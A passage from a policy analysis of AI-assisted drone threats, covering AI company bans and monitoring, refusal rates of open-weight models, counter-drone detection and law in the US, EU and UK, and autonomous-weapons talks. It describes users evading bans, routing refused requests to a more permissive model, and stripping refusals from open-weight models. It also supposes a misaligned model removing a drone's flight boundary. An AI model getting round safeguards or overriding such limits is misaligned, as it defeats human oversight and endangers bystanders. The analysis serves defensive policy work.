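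This kind of review requires records, and keeping them reduces privacy. Some business customers use services that do not retain their conversations. A company might choose such a service to protect its patients' data or unpublished designs. But Anthropic found that a platform giving scientists covert access to Claude had used one to hide what the scientists were doing.

Reviewers also see a lot of innocent work. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A similar search for people-tracking software would expose the work of rescue teams and film crews. A company could reduce the intrusion by having a person read conversations only after an automated system has found several warning signs, and by deleting older records on a fixed schedule. However, early deletion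 would make it harder to recognise a harmful project carried out over a long time.

### Bans and warnings

Banning an account does not necessarily stop the person behind it. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind the covert platform for scientists and worked with partners to shut down the networks it used, but the platform's operator regained access within days. Anthropic also banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second group of accounts.

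A banned offender still has to spend time and money to regain access, and repeated attempts may help investigators link his accounts. But by the time Anthropic banned the rocket developers in Yemen, they had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

Warning other companies matters because users can switch models. The operator of the platform for scientists programmed it to send a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with government authorities. Without such a warning, the competitor might have seen only the isolated requests that reached its model.

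Authorities can question a suspect or search for a drone, which AI companies cannot do. The arrests of teenagers in Hungary and Pakistan followed information from AI companies. But a mistaken warning about a user can do much more damage than a mistaken refusal, especially if several companies act on it and the user never learns why. More serious consequences should require stronger evidence, and banned users need a way to appeal.

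### Identity checks and trusted users

Checking users' identities would make bans harder to evade and might deter people who know that the police could trace their requests. It would do less to reveal a user's intentions, since a stalker, for example, can have a genuine passport and no criminal record.

Identity checks also create risks. A company that stores identity documents alongside private conversations becomes a more attractive target for thieves. Some people lack accepted documents, and others, such as journalists under a repressive government, have good reasons not to give their names.

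In a trusted-user programme, a company gives fuller access to people or institutions that verify their identity and show a legitimate need, while everyone else gets a more restricted service. Anthropic believes this is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, and says other AI companies have taken similar steps. A similar programme for drones could let a mountain rescue service obtain tracking software that the company would refuse to an unknown user.

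Such a programme would help well-known rescue services most. A volunteer group might have the same need but no official status, and a student might have only an idea. If approval took weeks, a team looking for someone who went missing that morning would benefit only if it had already applied.

Institutional credentials also do not guarantee that access will be used safely. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, some at credible institutions, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. A police officer with approved access could misuse it to follow a former partner. Criminals could steal a trusted account, as they have stolen companies' AI keys.

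Strict checks are harder to justify for drone tracking than for dangerous pathogens. Many more people have an ordinary use for tracking, the worst likely outcome is much less severe, and consumer drones that follow their owners are already on sale. A reasonable compromise might be to leave general flight software open to everyone and ask for more evidence only from users who want to find and follow a particular person at a distance. Rescue teams would still have to pass that check, but skiers and most students would not.

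### The limit set by open-weight models

Almost all these safeguards depend on a company receiving the request. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, only the model's trained refusals remain. People who have a model's parameters can also modify it so that it no longer refuses.

Even unmodified open-weight models agree to many harmful requests. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, compared four models on tasks for AI agents, including 194 direct requests for malicious help.

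| Model | Fully refused direct malicious requests | Refused harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 71.6% | 1.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.8% | 0% |
| K2-Horizon | 58.2% | 0% |

GLM-5.2's 1.8 per cent represents one mistake in only 57 harmless tasks. It refused the most malicious requests and almost no legitimate ones, which is more encouraging than the trade-off in the 2024 drone benchmark. But these were not drone tasks, and *SayDo* suggests that open-weight models may refuse much less when they control a machine.

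A company that hosts an open-weight model can still refuse requests, keep records and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. However, many companies can host the same model, and a user rejected by one can try another or run the model himself.

Losing access to a closed model may still set a hostile operator back, as Kimi K3's weak results in the simulated vehicle test suggest. One user in China already had a fallback. While using Claude to build software for attacking air defences, he also ran another model on his own network, which Anthropic's ban could not remove.

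Anthropic also warns that another developer can train a model on Claude's answers and gain some of Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but a developer that copies a model's engineering skill may have no reason to copy its refusals. Anthropic says open-weight models have many benefits and calls for urgent research into safeguards that would still work after these models are released.

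### A gap in testing

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with the leading AI companies to test models before release. These agreements cover cybersecurity, biological risks and chemical weapons. There appears to be no plan to systematically measure how models respond to other requests for help with terrorism.

An attack with an ordinary drone could easily fall outside all three categories, because it needs no pathogen or chemical weapon, and an attacker who owns the drone does not have to hack anything. A model could pass every test under these agreements and still help someone plan such an attack when asked.

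Anthropic's simulated drone tests fill only part of this gap, because they measure whether a model can write the software but not whether it would agree to. A fuller test would measure both how often a model helps and how useful its help is. It could present the same drone task with a harmful purpose, a legitimate purpose and no stated purpose, which would also show how often the safeguards block legitimate users such as rescuers.

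## Detection, law and public policy

Safeguards on an AI company's servers cannot stop a drone that is already in the air. People near the drone, usually police officers or security guards, have to notice it, decide whether it is a threat, find out who is responsible, and stop it lawfully without endangering anyone below.

Defenders may have very little time to respond. A drone flying at 19 metres a second, the top speed of Europe's lighter classes of consumer drone, covers 500 metres in about 26 seconds. Finding the person responsible can take far longer, and investigators sometimes fail, as they did after the drone intrusions at US military sites in 2024.

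### Noticing the drone

A counter-drone system usually starts with sensors. Radar sends out radio waves and detects their echoes, but the European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) notes that small drones return weak echoes and that terrain also reflects the waves. Other sensors detect rotor noise or heat, measure distance with laser pulses, or film the sky. Radio receivers can pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot, although Paterson and Khalil say these receivers can have difficulty identifying modified or custom-built aircraft.

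Every sensor misses some drones, so the Commission recommends combining several sensors and using software to merge their results. This is expensive, and each system covers only a small area and needs constant monitoring, so a city cannot protect every school, stadium and substation this way.

The Commission also wants to detect drones using mobile phone networks, which already cover most populated places. A network could flag a SIM card that moves quickly along a path no phone would normally take. This raises a privacy concern, because the network would presumably have to analyse the movements of ordinary phones too. For drones without a mobile connection, a newer technique would turn 5G antennas into radar sensors, but telecommunications companies are still testing it.

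### Deciding whether it is a threat

A surveyor's drone can look exactly like a stalker's from the ground. Remote ID helps to tell them apart by having drones broadcast their identity and position. Paterson and Khalil report that the United States requires it for most registered drones, the European Union has required it for many drones since 2024, and Japan requires it for those over 100 grams. Like a number plate, the broadcast contains a number rather than a name, and the authorities can use it to look up who registered the drone.

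Suppose a stadium detects 1,000 drones in a year and two of them are hostile. If 950 of the harmless drones broadcast a valid identity and the hostile ones do not, guards can concentrate on the other 50. Each of those has a 4 per cent chance of being hostile, compared with 0.2 per cent for a drone picked at random from all 1,000.

Paterson and Khalil suggest that guards treat unidentified drones near sensitive sites as potentially hostile. In this example, 48 of the 50 unidentified drones are harmless, so the lack of identification would be a sensible reason to look more closely but a poor reason to shoot. A valid identity does not prove good intentions, since a stalker can register his drone like anyone else. EU officials admit in The Straits Times' *EU eyes tighter registration, no-fly zones to tackle drone threats* that tighter controls will not stop people determined to cause trouble,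 but say the controls will help authorities recognise legitimate flights quickly.

### Finding who is responsible

Police can use Remote ID to find the person who registered a drone, but that person may not be the one commanding it. If an outsider has taken over a surveyor's drone, or an AI model has removed its flight boundary, the police will find the surveyor. They should not assume the surveyor is guilty, but finding them is still useful because they want the flight to end and may have a remote control that can end it. A phone call could therefore be safer than any counter-drone equipment.

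A hostile operator has no reason to cooperate. If the drone broadcasts no identity, the police may have to recover the aircraft, trace its parts or look for witnesses to find the operator. They can do this after the flight, so they may catch the operator even if they could not prevent the harm.

### Stopping it without hurting anyone

The Commission lists a wide range of countermeasures, and the table groups them by what they do.

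| Countermeasure | How it works | Danger to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns out the drone's radio or satellite signals | Can disrupt phones, emergency radio and aircraft navigation |
| Cyber takedown | Uses the drone's own communications to take control of it | Loss of control if the attempt goes wrong |
| Network disconnection | A phone company blocks the drone's SIM card | May cut off the wrong customer |
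| Drone catcher | Captures the aircraft, for example with a net | The drone may fall if the capture fails |
| Laser or high-power microwave | Damages the drone or its electronics | A falling drone, and possible damage to other equipment |
| Gun, missile or interceptor drone | Destroys the drone or knocks it down | Debris and missed shots |

Military counter-drone systems depend heavily on physical force and broad jamming, which Paterson and Khalil consider unacceptably risky in populated areas outside a war. Even an unarmed drone can injure someone if it falls into a crowd. If a drone is only filming, the safest response may be to move people away and follow it until it lands.

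A cyber takedown can be gentler because police may be able to land the drone somewhere safe, but it depends on the same kind of weakness that an intruder would use. Autonomy Global's *Securing the Skies* reports that EU rules already require some larger classes of consumer drone to have communication links that resist unlawful interference. Such links protect the surveyor's drone from intruders, but they probably also make a hostile operator's drone harder for police to take over.

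### When there is no radio link

Much counter-drone equipment is designed for aircraft that a person steers by radio. A drone flown by onboard software may have no link to its operator for a receiver to detect or a jammer to cut. Without that link, the police also lose a signal that might have led them to the operator.

Some AI-controlled drones lack this advantage. A large model on a remote server needs a connection to send each new command, so cutting the connection leaves the autopilot with only the instructions it already has. Small models that fit on the aircraft, like the one Park and colleagues retrained, are a greater problem for defenders. As these models improve, equipment that targets the radio link will become less useful.

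Defenders can still detect an autonomous drone because it makes noise, gives off heat and reflects radar. However, they may have to stop it physically, and the physical methods in the table are the more dangerous ones. Greater autonomy therefore raises the risk to bystanders even when the defence succeeds.

### Built-in flight limits

Manufacturers can also build limits into drones. Geofencing is software that stops a drone from taking off or flying in a restricted area. A weaker form, geo-awareness, only warns the pilot.

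In November 2025, DJI said it would switch from strict geofencing to warnings. The change affects many pilots, because DJI's share of the world market for consumer drones is about 70 per cent. A warning is enough for a tourist unaware of a nearby airport, but it won't stop someone who flies there deliberately. Strict geofencing would at least force that person to disable the software or find another drone, though Paterson and Khalil note that malicious users can do both.

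Geofencing probably protects the EU less than Paterson and Khalil suggest in their Lowy brief. They write that EU law already mandates it, but the Commission, which is the more reliable source on its own rules, describes it as a future function. In its plan, the Commission aims to establish the technical requirements by 2027.

On 18 September 2026, EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, published proposals to tighten the rules on identification. According to *Réglementation européenne* (Fred, 2026), an article on the French drone site Helicomicro, people who fly drones of more than 100 grams would have to register and complete basic training, and their drones would have to broadcast Remote ID. The general threshold for registration is currently 250 grams. Authorities would check each applicant's identity, possibly through an electronic identity card or a bank, to stop people registering under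 false names.

The proposals would loosen some rules. At present, a drone below the weight threshold may still have to be registered if it carries a camera. EASA would drop that requirement, so the lightest camera drones could go unregistered. These drones can carry little, but they could still be used to film through windows. Pilots of the smallest class of drone could also change its height limit, which is now fixed at 120 metres, although they would still have to obey the legal limit.

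Home-built drones over 100 grams would need Remote ID to fly in the low-risk "open" category. A builder could still leave it out, but the police would then have a reason to act against him. Some drones already on the market would be exempt, so the change would take years to reach every aircraft even if the EU adopted it soon.

### Who may disable a drone in the United States

DroneXL (2025) reports that until the end of 2025, only certain federal agencies, such as the Department of Defense and the FBI, could legally disable drones. State and local police who tried risked breaking federal law, because reading a drone's signals could count as wiretapping and destroying an aircraft in flight is a crime.

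The SAFER SKIES Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, now exempts state, local and tribal authorities from both laws in certain circumstances, according to the US law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). Police and prison officers may detect, track, seize, disable or destroy a drone that poses a credible threat to people or critical infrastructure, according to Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*. They first need training and certification, and Autonomy Global's *Breaking the Law Within the Law* describes a new FBI centre that provides the training.

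The exemption does not cover private citizens, so a woman who sees a drone outside her bedroom window may not shoot it down, even with good reason. She has to call the police, whose new powers will help her only if the local force has trained officers and suitable equipment.

The Justice and Homeland Security departments published detailed rules for these operations on 6 July 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports. The FCC, which regulates radio, took steps to get counter-drone equipment to trained local officers. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, has asked the FCC to reconsider, arguing among other things that one ruling contradicts the agency's earlier interpretation of jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). Congress has renewed the federal agencies' counter-drone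 powers through 2028, according to Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* (2026).

Operators who fly drones into restricted airspace without permission face penalties of up to $100,000, confiscation of the drone or federal criminal charges, as Holland & Knight (2026) explained during the 2026 football World Cup. The biggest change for manufacturers came in December 2025, when the FCC added DJI to a list of companies whose new products it bars from the US market. Paterson and Khalil warn that this could harm American police and rescue services, many of which depend on DJI's drones.

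### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU sets common rules for drone makers and operators, but each member state decides who may stop a drone. The Commission found that these national laws differ greatly and that some countries have none. Generally, only the armed forces and specialised police units may jam drones, send them false satellite signals or use physical force against them. A company that runs a power station may therefore detect a drone overhead but have no legal right to stop it.

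The Commission plans to study a common legal framework, which could be in place by 2030. Germany is moving sooner. Paterson and Khalil report that it has prepared a change to its aviation security law that would let the armed forces neutralise drones over critical infrastructure, and is drafting reforms to give the police counter-drone tools.

EU makers and operators already have more detailed duties. Manufacturers of several classes of consumer drone must include tamper-resistant Remote ID, and from December 2027 most drones sold in the EU will have to meet mandatory cybersecurity requirements under the Cyber Resilience Act. The cybersecurity requirements are aimed at takeovers, which registration does little to prevent. A secure login or a signed update would help protect the surveyor's drone even from an intruder in another country.

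After the 2018 disruption at Gatwick airport, the United Kingdom passed an act in 2021 that gave the police more powers against drones and created restricted zones around critical infrastructure and other sensitive sites. Australia is more cautious about countermeasures. Even possessing a jammer is illegal there, with narrow exemptions, and the police may use counter-drone tools only in exceptional circumstances, though the government is considering wider powers.

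### Stalking and surveillance by drone

Stalking is usually a crime whatever equipment the stalker uses. The US federal stalking statute covers placing someone under surveillance with intent to harass or intimidate, and it normally allows up to five years in prison if nobody is seriously hurt. Most stalking cases fall under state law, and some states also restrict filming people from a drone.

In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 lists following and spying on a person as examples of stalking. The maximum sentence is ten years if the stalker makes the victim fear violence or causes serious alarm or distress. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to make certain forms of cyberstalking a crime by June 2027. These include repeated surveillance through information technology that is likely to cause serious harm, a definition that could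 well cover surveillance with a camera drone.

These laws generally require a pattern of behaviour, so a single flight past a window may not be enough. The victim also has to know who flew the drone or help the police find out. Remote ID could supply that evidence if she or the police record the number the drone broadcasts. A very light drone without Remote ID, or one that a stalker built himself, would not broadcast a number.

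### The Lowy Institute's proposals

Paterson and Khalil want every country to have a national counter-drone task force that brings together the police, the aviation regulator and the intelligence services. At present, it is often unclear which agency is responsible. The task force would test equipment under realistic civilian conditions and match it to likely threats. The United States already has a similar unit, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the purchase of systems that bring down small drones.

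These task forces would share what they learn with one another. Countries would not need identical laws to do this. A police force that is not allowed to jam signals could still learn from another country which nets work, or which sensors register birds as drones.

The most ambitious proposal, safety by design, would have governments ban the import and sale of drones without working Remote ID and geofencing. Their own inspectors would check the products instead of trusting the manufacturer. If the main markets agreed on the same standards, a company like DJI would have to comply or lose most of its customers. Without that agreement, manufacturers could design for the least demanding country and sell to the others online.

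Paterson and Khalil admit that these rules cannot cover parts that people 3D-print at home. They suggest a shared database of prohibited designs, which file-sharing sites and printer manufacturers could use to block production. Similar filters already exist for printed guns, but gun parts have few innocent uses. Many printed drone parts are for hobby or commercial aircraft, so the list would have to be short to avoid blocking legitimate work.

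The proposals would probably do most to reduce accidents and careless flights. They would also help prevent some hostile flights, because lone attackers often use drones they can buy. Neither the task forces nor the design rules would do much about a skilled group that builds its own aircraft and writes its own software, perhaps with AI. Safety by design could protect people from a misaligned model only if the model cannot change the drone's built-in limits, which none of the proposals guarantees.

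### Objections on cost, privacy and police power

Cost limits how far any government can extend this protection. SecurityInfoWatch's *2026 Safer Skies Act Paves the Way for Drone Defense* reports that the US government has set aside $500 million for counter-drone work in 2026 and 2027. An equal split among the country's roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies would give each about $28,000 for sensors, countermeasures, training and staff, but most of the money will probably go to large events and major cities. Safety by design would shift some of the cost to manufacturers and their customers, but Paterson and Khalil acknowledge that customs inspections and market checks would also be expensive.

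The privacy objection applies to lawful drone users as well as to people on the ground. Remote ID can reveal where a pilot is standing, and a stranger who dislikes drones could use it to confront the pilot. Identity checks create another collection of personal documents that could be stolen. The US exemption from wiretapping law lets police intercept some communications. This may be necessary to stop a dangerous drone, but it needs firm limits on what police record and keep.

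Police could also misuse the power to disable drones, for example by bringing down a journalist's drone at a protest and claiming that it looked threatening. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body that represents employers, workers and civil society, supports the Commission's plan but wants clear thresholds for intervention. It also asks for proportionate measures, data protection and democratic accountability, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urged to bolster drone defences as threats to airspace rise*. The EESC's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) records that the committee adopted this opinion by 214 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions.

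Paterson and Khalil say that the task forces they propose should work within legal and ethical limits, but they do not explain how an outsider could challenge a mistake. Their brief is part of a project funded by the Australian Federal Police, though the views in it are their own. Public records of each use of force, with a stated reason, would make the proposals easier to accept and would show whether the equipment works.

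### International talks on autonomous weapons

Police powers and product rules mostly concern civilian drones. Governments are separately discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that many military drones do not fit this definition, because a person chooses the target, and that an autonomous weapon does not have to use AI.

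The talks on autonomous weapons take place under a 1980 convention that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules. An expert group had already settled on possible elements of an agreement, but not on whether the agreement should be binding.

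The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker result. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), countries gave the expert group two years to develop an agreement and recommend what legal force it should have. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity.

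Existing humanitarian law applies to AI-controlled drones used in armed conflict. It requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. It does not specify how much control a person must keep over a weapon that chooses its own targets, which is one reason many governments want new rules.

A treaty would bind the states that join it, but another prohibition is unlikely to deter someone who is already willing to break the law against murder. The treaty could still make a drone attack harder by reducing the supply of weapons. The UN human rights office warns that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become more accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. If fewer states produced such weapons, thieves and smugglers would have fewer to obtain. This would not affect someone who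 buys an ordinary drone and uses AI to write the software.

The law can only influence the people who build the model, connect it to a drone and decide what it may do, because an AI system cannot sign a treaty and the threat of prison does not deter it. A government could require a surveyor using such a drone to set, before the flight begins, a boundary that the model cannot change. It could also hold a company responsible for removing such a boundary to save money.
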